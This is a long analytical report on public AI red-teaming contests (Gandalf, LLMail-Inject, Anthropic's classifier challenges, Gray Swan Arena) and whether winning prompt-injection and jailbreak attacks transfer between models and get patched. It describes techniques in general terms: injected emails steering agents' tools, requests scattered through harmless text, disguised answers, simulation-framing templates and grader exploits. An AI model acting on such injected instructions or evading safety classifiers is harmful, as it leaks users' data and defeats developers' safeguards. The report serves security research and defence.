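To build their b3 benchmark, Bazinska and colleagues reran every successful attack on all seven models and kept the 210 with the best average scores. They then ran those attacks on 34 models, repeating each test five times. The applications and attacks stayed the same, so the benchmark shows fairly directly what happens when a developer changes only the model.

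The attacks' success varied widely between models. Each model's vulnerability score is the average success of the attacks against it, from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.20, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.28, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 0.59. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the lowest score of all.

A developer can't reliably predict these differences from a model's size or general ability. Reasoning made most models more secure, but it made two of the smallest less secure. Without reasoning, larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to be more secure, yet the two most capable in the study, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. The ranking also varied by type of attack, so a model that doesn't reveal its instructions may still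 misuse its tools.

Switching to a cheaper model can therefore reopen weaknesses even if the rest of the application stays the same. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning, would have raised the vulnerability score from 0.36 to 0.50.

The researchers kept only attacks that worked across several models, so the scores, like those in Tensor Trust's benchmark, are not transfer rates. The chosen 210 averaged 0.56 on the seven original models, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks the researchers released. But they found that the models in the trial were, on average, about as vulnerable as those no player had attacked, so the best attacks evidently exploited something that many models share. Their success on a new model is good evidence that the strongest few transfer, but it doesn't show whether the other 10,000 or so do.

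Proprietary models also had an advantage over open ones because Bazinska and colleagues reached them through the vendors' services, which can include extra filters. The open models ran without such filters, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The researchers measured only security, so a model could improve its score by being less useful, the problem that Tensor Trust's correct-code test exposed.

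The researchers said they were contacting the affected vendors before releasing the data, so that the vendors could patch their models. The paper gives no vendor replies, fix dates or repeat tests. The researchers describe the weaknesses as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because following instructions in ordinary language is what makes these models useful. They kept the strongest attacks private to limit misuse and to stop vendors from tuning their models to the test. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check whether a later model resists those attacks.

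### What has changed in the game since 2023

There appears to be no public patch record for Gandalf, so its history has to come from Lakera's occasional remarks and from players' write-ups.

Plushcap's *Lakera on HN*, a list of links posted to the forum Hacker News, shows that the game was posted there on 11 May 2023 and Mathys's account of the levels on 14 June. Lakera had made level 4 harder by then. In July 2024 Lakera redesigned the site but said the levels were "exactly as they used to be".

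Players' accounts mostly agree with that for the first seven levels. *Gandalf.Lakera.ai_solutions* (0xricksanchez, 2024) lists the same passwords for levels 5 to 7 as Mathys does, and *Hacking Gandalf*, a walkthrough from June 2026, has the same passwords for all seven. Its author beat them all with the kinds of techniques Mathys had illustrated three years earlier, so the techniques still work. Nobody appears to have published a systematic rerun of the exact 2023 messages.

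Unchanged passwords don't prove that the rest of the game is unchanged. Mathys doesn't give the version of the model that plays Gandalf, and Lakera could have replaced it without any player noticing. Chance also affects the results. *Hacking Gandalf* reports that on level 7 the same message failed about as often as it worked.

The share of players who win is also a poor guide to whether the defences have changed. Mathys wrote in 2023 that only 8% of players got past level 7, while Lakera reported in 2024 that almost 17% had reached the final level. Published solutions could easily explain the rise. Some write-ups from late 2024 may also describe the levels of the randomised experiment instead of the usual ones, because Lakera made the experiment the default for a growing share of visitors.

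Level 8 has probably changed over time. Commenters on the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills* (2023) suspected that Lakera kept updating it, and by April 2024 0xricksanchez was labelling it "v2.0". It could be beaten around that time. *gandalf uncloaked* (2024) describes beating it in February, after several tricks from earlier levels had failed and the level had turned out to answer only in English. In June, a reply to a forum post by RazvanN (2024) described beating it too.

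Two years later, *Hacking Gandalf* tried several published solutions to level 8, and none worked. The walkthrough suggests that Lakera may add each published trick to the defences, but acknowledges that model updates, randomness or a lack of skill could also explain the failures. Even if Lakera did patch level 8, nobody outside the company knows when it learned of any particular solution or when it blocked it, so the time to fix is unknown. For levels 1 to 7, there is little sign that Lakera has tried to fix anything since the first weeks.

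## LLMail-Inject and Anthropic's classifier challenge: contests against companies' own defences

None of the published Gandalf results test Lakera's own product, but Microsoft and Anthropic have each run a contest that came closer to testing a product. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which opened in December 2024, included a filter that it already sold. Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 tested classifiers that it was preparing to deploy. These contests only partly show whether attacks transfer to the products, because both left out other parts of the product and both companies have since changed the defences.

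### An email assistant under attack

LLMail-Inject simulated an email program whose language-model assistant could read a user's messages and act on them, for instance by sending an email. Players acted as an outsider who could only send the user an email. They won a level if the assistant then took a particular action the user hadn't requested.

This is indirect prompt injection. A single email had to be among the messages the assistant read, get past the defence, and make the model use its tools as the attacker intended. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes scenarios that differed in how many emails the assistant read and where the attacker's email appeared among them. In some, the assistant didn't retrieve that email by default, or the player also had to get data out of the inbox.

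The organisers, from Microsoft and two European research institutions, used five defences and told players which one they faced.

| Defence | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | A classifier looks for known injection techniques in the incoming text | Commercial product |
| Spotlighting | The application marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions | Research method that Microsoft also uses and offers to customers |
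| TaskTracker | A classifier examines the model's internal states for signs that it has drifted from its task | Research method |
| Judge model | A language model decides whether the text is an attack | General technique |
| Combination | All four together | Built for the contest |

Microsoft sells Prompt Shields through its Azure cloud service and says it updates the classifier continually (Microsoft, 2025). Players faced each defence on both Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Combining the defences and models with four scenarios gave 40 levels.

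The first round ended in February 2025, after 621 people in 224 teams had made 370,724 attempts. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 208,095 unique attacks from 839 participants over both rounds, so at least 44% of the first round's attempts must have repeated an email that someone had already sent. Repeats were likely because each attempt counted against only one level, and players could try a promising email on many.

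The two best teams each solved 36 of the 40 levels, and the next two each solved 35. Each defence had eight levels, so both leading teams must have beaten every defence, including the combination, in at least half of its levels. The four levels that each leading team failed could have been the combination's four levels on GPT-4o-mini, so the totals don't prove that either team beat the combination on that model. They also don't show how often an attack worked, because a team needed only one success to solve a level.

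This is fairly direct evidence about Prompt Shields, a commercial product. The same version would presumably have missed the same emails in a customer's application. The harm would have depended on the customer's model and on what the application allowed it to do.

### The second round as a patch

Microsoft opened a second round on 13 March 2025, within six weeks of the end of the first. It reused two of the scenarios but strengthened the defences. The main addition was a blocklist designed to stop the first round's successful attacks and paraphrases of them. The organisers also cleaned the incoming text, rewrote the judge model's instructions, installed the latest version of Prompt Shields and moved TaskTracker to newer models. They changed the system prompt and the user's request to discourage the model from following instructions in emails.

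Few games get a patch like this, let alone on a known date. But the failure of old winning emails in the second round is weak evidence of better security, because the organisers had built the blocklist from those emails. New attacks are a better test, although the organisers changed so many things at once that a difference between the rounds can't show which change helped. The players had also learned more by then, partly because Microsoft's announcement included the leading teams' remarks on their strategies.

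For one of these changes, the organisers rewrote the user's request to include a warning, which they could do because they had invented the user. A vendor doesn't choose what its customers type, so it would have to put the warning in the system prompt or add it to each request automatically.

The six weeks don't measure how long it takes to fix Prompt Shields either. Microsoft had a newer version ready by March but didn't say in its announcement whether any of the improvements came from the contest. A blocklist made for a game also needs much less testing than one that will sort millions of customers' emails.

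Much of that testing concerns false positives. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a known fault in which detectors flag harmless text because it contains words such as "ignore" or "cancel". Both words are common in ordinary email, so the paper tests its own detector on deliberately difficult harmless examples.

### How much of the contest applies to Microsoft's products

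Some of Microsoft's products have safeguards that no level of the contest included. In the game, the assistant could send an email by itself. In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot assistant can draft a message, but the user has to approve and send it. An attack that won in the game would therefore produce at most a strange draft, unless the user sent it without noticing anything wrong.

Microsoft also blocks some of the routes by which data could leave, even if the model has been tricked. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through an image link, the company blocked that route and others like it, including certain untrusted links. These blocks don't depend on recognising an attack, so getting an email past Prompt Shields doesn't defeat them. Microsoft says it doesn't rely on stopping every injection. LLMail-Inject is therefore good evidence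 about the filter and the two models, but it shows little about how easily someone could steal a Copilot user's data.

In one respect the game was harder than a real attack, because players couldn't read the assistant's replies. The overall winner, @0xSombra, pointed out that a real attacker would experiment on their own account first. An attacker may therefore learn more from a failed attempt on a product than players did from one in the contest.

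Some of the winning methods were also specific to the models. A team from the security company Trend Micro said it had tailored its attacks to how the two models distribute their attention across a text. Like the rare string in Tensor Trust, such an attack may fail on a different model. The part that gets past the Prompt Shields filter might still work unchanged, but the part that controls the model would need rewriting.

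Other researchers have since used the emails to test detectors. *CourtGuard* (2025), which presents a detector made of several cooperating language models, joined each email's subject and body into one text to classify. Such a test measures whether the detector recognises an attempted attack, but not whether the email would still work on a newer assistant. The dataset also includes players' failed attempts, so a detector is credited with catching many emails that were never dangerous.

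### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic's contest tested a defence against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the model's answer. Its "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden content in plain language. It might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Anthropic had a language model write large numbers of requests and answers in each category. The researchers translated and reworded these, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. The output classifier judges the answer again after every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can cut off an answer partway through.

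Because Anthropic controls every layer, it could measure what each one contributed. The researchers took a random sample of messages from an earlier, private contest and ran them on different versions of the system:

- A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16%.
- Safety training reduced this to about 14%.
- An added input classifier reduced it to 2%.
- Both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

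Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because participants had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer very harmful. Still, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection against these messages. A jailbreak that beat only a safety-trained model, such as the one that worked in Tensor Trust's joke test, would be weak evidence of what could get past this system.

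### The private bounty of 2024

The earlier contest ran for two months in 2024. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and 183 actively participated. They tried to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the contest (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

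None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. Nine answered more than six questions in that much detail. When the researchers required the full detail, no report answered more than five.

Anthropic's prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, which is a strong result. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chatbot. The test therefore measured a much stricter guardrail than customers would have accepted, and is not direct evidence about Claude as a commercial product.

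The bounty also produced one apparent universal jailbreak through a software error. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A product can easily have such a flaw when the contest version does not, or the reverse, even if both use identical classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed only at chemical weapons. They used a smaller model, expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. On about 10,000 machine-generated attacks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

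### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by such classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. An automatic grader checked whether the player's result contained enough of the detail in an unrestricted model's answer.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that the company updated during and after the challenge, reports results for the 339 participants who passed the first level. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. In all, 13,960 people tried the challenge, spending over 10,000 hours on more than 800,000 chats. Four people passed every level, which is 1.2% of those who passed the first level and 0.03% of everyone who tried. The 1.2% figure is probably better for judging the defence against capable attackers, but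 it excludes everyone who failed the first level.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, because the method needed substantial changes for some questions and the last question required supplying parts of the answer in advance. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions but had no single method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

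A universal jailbreak should also work on a ninth question that was not in the contest, but jailbreaks tuned separately for each question may not. Three of the four complete wins are therefore much weaker evidence about other requests than a reader might assume from "passed all levels".

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal of the private bounty, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic answers that making such a weapon takes many difficult steps, so an attacker needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

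That argument is reasonable for someone who depends entirely on the model, but much weaker for someone who already knows or can look up most of the steps and needs help with one or two. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, which announced the classifiers' first deployment, says they are not meant to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal. A partial bypass can therefore work on the product without counting as a failure by the company's standard.

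The grading adds some uncertainty. In the private bounty, many of the best reports exploited the grader by asking a milder question or by producing very long answers that happened to include the expected terms. In the public challenge, the grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that fixing these problems would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped just short of the end.

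### Whether the transfer problem disappears

In February 2025, the public version of Claude was easier to attack than the one in the challenge. Sharma and colleagues describe the usual deployment at the time as a model that relied only on its safety training. A message that failed in the contest might have worked on the ordinary chatbot. The contest tested a future product, so its results don't show how well the public version resisted attacks.

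Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and they still differed from those in the challenge. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the deployed classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Players in the public challenge had spent 3,700 hours on eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The winning techniques might still have worked for biological questions, but the contest hadn't tested that.

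The deployed system also had layers that the game lacked. Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards to find jailbreaks that got through. It also exempts some users, whom it has checked by hand, from the usual blocking, so the contest's defence doesn't apply to them.

Account enforcement may matter more. The 339 participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, and nobody lost an account for being blocked too often. Anthropic says that on a real service it could watch for and investigate people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

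Players also had a grader to tell them when an answer was good enough. A would-be weapon maker would have to find out by trying the instructions, which is slower and more dangerous. The grader therefore probably made the contest easier than real misuse, as Anthropic argues. Lacking a grader matters less to an attacker with enough expertise to judge the answers.

On 5 February, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours participants spent. Without the money, fewer people would presumably have persisted into the sixth day. But a criminal group or a government could pay for far more than a few days' work, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might produce stronger attacks.

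Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week so that players could search a fixed target for weaknesses. On a product, it aims to strengthen the classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak "within days to weeks", using the retraining method that Peng and colleagues tested. A patch that took days might have arrived after the first win but before the challenge ended, while one that took weeks would have come too late to affect the contest. That timeline is only a goal, and Anthropic's report on the May deployment gives no dates for actual repairs.

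There is no such date for the February bypass either. The challenge closed about two days after the first complete win, and the classifiers weren't yet protecting a product, so there was no live system to patch and retest.

A better design is to have participants attack the deployed system itself, so that a successful attack does not have to transfer to another system. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4, converting a private bounty into a continuing one against the classifiers then in use. The bounty still relies on selected participants and a fixed list of test questions, so it may miss weaknesses that appear only with other requests. The choice of questions can greatly affect the results. In the private contest of 2024, more than 30 reports included answers to the easiest question, but only four included answers to the hardest.

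### What the next generation changed

In January 2026, Anthropic published a successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two weaknesses of the original system. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in disguised language, which could get past a classifier that checked only the answer.

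The paper calls these vulnerabilities novel, but Anthropic had already listed codes and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones among the methods that succeeded in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of the defence that protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, a later model than the one in the public challenge. So at least one general technique from the contest still worked against a later version of the defence. It is unknown whether the exact winning messages still worked.

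Disguises can make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, two attacks of this general type reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A method can therefore get past the classifiers and still produce answers too unreliable to use. The difference between the two results suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

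The main fix was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. Used alone, it took 50% more compute than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, and later replaced that first classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the internal states the model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier and does not refuse anything by itself.

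In these tests, an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative cost of the classifiers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
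| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, about a quarter of the original's, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the two versions were equally robust and their 14 vulnerabilities had fallen at random across their queries, the final version would have had one or none about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a difference that large from the original slightly less than 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps, but it doesn't establish which of the newer systems is strongest. The protected models also differed, and the bounty's questions and payments changed partway through.

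The evidence on universal jailbreaks has the same limits. Participants found four attacks that got the original design to answer every question at the half-detail standard, one that did so for the exchange classifier, and none for either later version. But a footnote reports that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final version was tested for about 1,700 hours, less than half the time people spent on the public challenge, and Anthropic says only that nobody has found a universal jailbreak "yet".

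The fall in running cost is much clearer. The original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. A defence that adds so little cost is easier to keep on for every user, so fewer customers are likely to be using a weaker version than the one participants attacked.

False positives fell less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The first comes from 5,000 conversations and measures how much classifiers aimed at chemical weapons increased refusals over an unprotected model. The second is the share of all traffic that the new system would have refused during a month's trial alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. In a more direct comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the original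 system refused 0.073% and the final version 0.050%, a drop of about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one, so Anthropic evidently accepted a few more refusals in exchange for a system that needs much less computing power.

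## Gray Swan Arena: rerunning winning attacks on other models

The Gray Swan Arena is a public website where people compete for prizes by attacking many companies' AI models. Gray Swan, the Pittsburgh company that runs it, also tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. After two of the contests, researchers tried the winning attacks on other models. These tests provide data on whether an attack that beats one company's model also beats another's. Microsoft's and Anthropic's contests couldn't show that, because each company tested its own defences.

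The Arena opened in September 2024, when most targets were chatbots. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive recalls that players often jailbroke open Chinese models within minutes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, but skilled players could usually beat them within about a day. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 contests, 147 tested models and more than $1 million in prizes.

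### The 2025 agent contest

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sponsored the contest with several AI companies. The models worked as agents in 44 simulated jobs, each with rules to follow. In one job, the agent was a medical clerk, and players had to get it to reveal another patient's records.

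Players made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. They succeeded at least once against every model in every scenario. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a higher success rate, 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions rather than attempts. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

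The organisers then built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the winning attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter judge model and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This gave them 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so players had found at least five that passed the filter for nearly every combination.

The organisers tried these attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios with ten.

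The second result counts a scenario as a failure if any of the ten attacks worked, so it can be near 100% even when most individual attacks fail. If each attack had an independent 25% chance of working, at least one of the ten would work 94% of the time. The any-of-ten figure is a reasonable measure of risk, because a real attacker can also try ten attacks, but it is a poor measure of how many game attacks transfer.

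The organisers also grouped the results by the model each attack had originally beaten. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models worked on more of the other models, and the less robust models were vulnerable to attacks that had first beaten almost any other model. The next contest produced clearer figures for this pattern.

### The indirect prompt injection contest

In March 2026, Gray Swan published the results of the agent contest whose rerun and success rates are cited above. The contest ran for three weeks and was smaller than the 2025 contest, with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. All the attacks were indirect, hidden in content such as emails, product reviews and code files.

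Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final results cover 37 of the 41 scenarios and exclude a four-scenario pilot round. Players succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

In most scenarios, an attack failed if the agent took the harmful action but revealed it in its reply. The success rates therefore understate how often agents took harmful actions, and revealing an action such as sending a company's accounts to a stranger doesn't undo the damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions on its reply in about 53% of those, which gives its 8.5% success rate. For Opus 4.5, the corresponding figures are about 2% and 24%.

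The organisers disguised the models' names differently for each player, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people, so Opus 4.5 is unlikely to have done well because few people tried to beat it. However, Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and several of the companies being tested helped develop the scenarios. Disguising the names can't rule out the possibility that the choice of scenarios affected the results.

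One of the models tested was SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Players found so many ways past it that 217 of the attacks chosen for the rerun had originally succeeded against it, compared with 182 against Grok 4, which was tested in more scenarios. Training against known injections was evidently not enough to protect SecAlign from people who could keep inventing new ones.

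### How the rerun worked

Rerunning every attempt on every model would have been impractical, so Dziemian and colleagues started with the successful attacks and removed duplicates. They then sampled up to nine successes for each combination of model and scenario. This left 2,679 attacks, as some combinations had fewer than nine successes and some had none.

The researchers sent each attack once to all 13 models, including the one it had originally worked on. They also tested two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning. Four of the 15 models couldn't process images, so they were sent only the 2,449 attacks that didn't involve screenshots.

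Overall, 53% of the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, and 51% worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, compared with 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

These averages depend heavily on which models the attacks originally beat. Of the 2,679 attacks, 935 (35%) came from wins against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. Only 44 (1.6%) came from wins against Opus 4.5, because players rarely beat it. A set with equal numbers from each model would have included more attacks that work on many models, so the averages would probably have been higher.

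The averages also include each model's own attacks. Opus 4.5's 2.5% success rate represents about 67 successful attacks. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against it worked again, so at least 22 of those 67 successes, about a third, were repeats rather than transfers from other models.

### Attacks on strong models worked on weak ones, but seldom the reverse

A table of source models against target models, which the researchers call a transfer matrix, avoids both problems. These are the most informative rows:

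| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks in the set | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that had beaten Opus 4.5 therefore had a good chance against any other model in the study. None of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, or at most one did if the researchers rounded to whole percentages. That sample is large enough to show that the true transfer rate is very low, even if it isn't zero.

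*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws the same conclusion. It comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that contributed to the analysis.

The top row is much less precise than the bottom one. If 44% of 44 independent attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 30% to 59%. The real uncertainty is larger because the attacks were not independent. They came from only about a third of the scenarios, and a handful of people may have written most of them, since the 50 most active players accounted for about 88% of the contest's activity. It is fairly safe to say that attacks on Opus 4.5 transferred well, but 44% and 81% are only rough estimates for the next such attack.

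Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks. That may be true, but the asymmetry doesn't prove it. The matrix would look much the same if all the attacks exploited a single weakness and each model fell to any attack above a certain strength. Any attack strong enough to work on Opus 4.5 would also work on Qwen3 VL, but most attacks just strong enough for Qwen3 VL would fail on Opus 4.5.

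It is also hard to tell whether attacks transfer because the two models are related or because the first model was hard to beat. Attacks that had beaten Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5. The two models come from the same company and probably share some training, but Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the hardest models to beat. Attacks that had beaten Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three Claude models in the contest, succeeded at most 10% of the time on Opus 4.5, so being in the same family was evidently not enough.

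An attack's recorded source model may also not be the one it was first developed on, because players could switch freely between models and adapt what worked on one for another. For example, an attack recorded against Opus 4.5 may have started on Gemini and beaten four other models along the way. Its later success on those four would partly repeat what the player had already seen. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the transfer results.

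Korgul and colleagues found the same pattern in web agents. A collection of 10,000 attacks on a weak model may be less useful for judging a strong product than 44 attacks on a strong model.

### Comparing the transfer rate with the rerun rate

Because many winning attacks failed even when repeated on the model they had beaten, a transfer rate is more informative when divided by the rerun rate:

relative transfer = transfer rate ÷ rerun rate

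Suppose 200 attacks have each beaten model A once. A tester repeats them on A and 100 work, so the rerun rate is 50%. The tester then tries all 200 on model B and 50 work, so the transfer rate is 25%. The ratio of the transfer rate to the rerun rate is one half.

Model B is therefore about half as vulnerable to these attacks as model A is on a second try.

The ratio can also be greater than 1. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 81% of the time on one other model. The paper gives their success rate when rerun on Opus 4.5 only as at least 50%. If that rate was 60%, the ratio would be 1.35, meaning the attacks worked more reliably on the other model than on the one they were chosen for beating.

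The asymmetry remains after this correction. Because the rerun rate is at least 50%, dividing by it can at most double a transfer rate. The 1% to 5% transfer rates of GPT-5's and GPT-5.1's attacks on Opus 4.5 could rise to at most 10%, and Qwen3 VL's 0% would stay at 0%.

The researchers repeated each attack only once, so a 50% rerun rate could mean either that every attack works half the time or that half of the attacks nearly always work and the rest hardly ever do. An attacker who can send each message ten times would succeed with almost every attack in the first case, but with only about half in the second. This difference could matter a great deal for products that don't limit attempts. Dziemian and colleagues say that several tries per attack would have been better.

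### One template, 21 scenarios

Most attacks in these contests were closely tailored to one scenario. To find exceptions, Dziemian and colleagues used software to group successful attacks with very similar wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one player, and had succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Broadly, these attacks presented the agent's situation as a simulation so that the agent would treat the inserted text as instructions from someone in charge.

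The 63 attacks in this group are evidence that the technique transfers with light editing, not that one message worked everywhere. They cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of nine models and 21 scenarios, and the player had to change a few words for each new goal. This is a weaker result than transfer of the exact text, but probably more useful to an attacker.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had reported a similar result in 2025. A single template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, neither of which was among the strongest models even then.

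Laboratory results from Peng and colleagues suggest that near-identical attacks may be easier to patch than 63 unrelated ones. But the player who invented the template could presumably invent another.

### The same attacks on a newer Gemini

The rerun also gives some evidence about fixes, because it included two generations of Google's model. The same 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. With so many attacks, chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

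The comparison is slightly biased against the older model, because the researchers chose 344 of the attacks for having beaten it. But even if all 344 worked again, the other attacks, which were found on other companies' models, must have succeeded about 37% of the time on the older model to produce the overall 45%. On Gemini 3 Pro, they succeeded at most about 18% of the time, so it was at least twice as resistant to them.

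This still doesn't show that Google deliberately patched the attacks. Google replaced the whole model, and many changes in training could have made the new one harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one general method, in which the company trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses so that it can fix them before wider release. A model trained this way might resist an Arena attack that nobody at the company had seen.

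A difference in reasoning settings could also explain a small part of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with reasoning turned on, but the paper doesn't give the setting for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers tested only Kimi K2 both ways, and 30% of the attacks worked on it with reasoning and 35% without.

A better test for a patch would run two sets of attacks on the same model before and after a known repair date, one set that the vendor had received and one that it hadn't. If only the attacks the vendor had received stopped working, it probably patched those specific attacks. If both sets became less effective by about the same amount, a general improvement would be more likely. The Gemini comparison has no known repair date and no second set of attacks, so it can't show how long a fix took.

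The rerun also doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would have done in the contest. Players had weeks to adapt their messages to the older model but couldn't adapt them to Gemini 3 Pro. About 430 of the old attacks still worked on it, and a player could have started from those.

### Who received the attacks

After the contest, Gray Swan divided the data according to who could use it for repairs:

| Recipient | Data |
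|---|---|
| AI companies that took part as partners | All attacks on their own models and on the open models |
| UK AISI and CAISI | The full dataset |
| The public | The testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL |

This arrangement keeps companies from seeing which attacks work on a competitor's product, but it also keeps the strongest attacks from the companies that most need them. The 44 selected attacks on Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, yet Anthropic was the only AI company that received them. Other developers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark on their models. They would learn how many of the attacks work, but not necessarily what to fix.

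Google's role is unclear, because the paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the companies that helped design the scenarios and has no authors from Google. Dziemian and colleagues say they share each company's data with "the respective frontier labs". They don't list the recipients, give dates, or report any vendor's response or fix.

Gray Swan released those 95 attacks because they had not worked on any closed model, which made them safe to publish. That also makes them the least useful attacks for testing products. If they all failed on a commercial chatbot, a researcher would learn almost nothing about its security.

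### How the contest differed from a product

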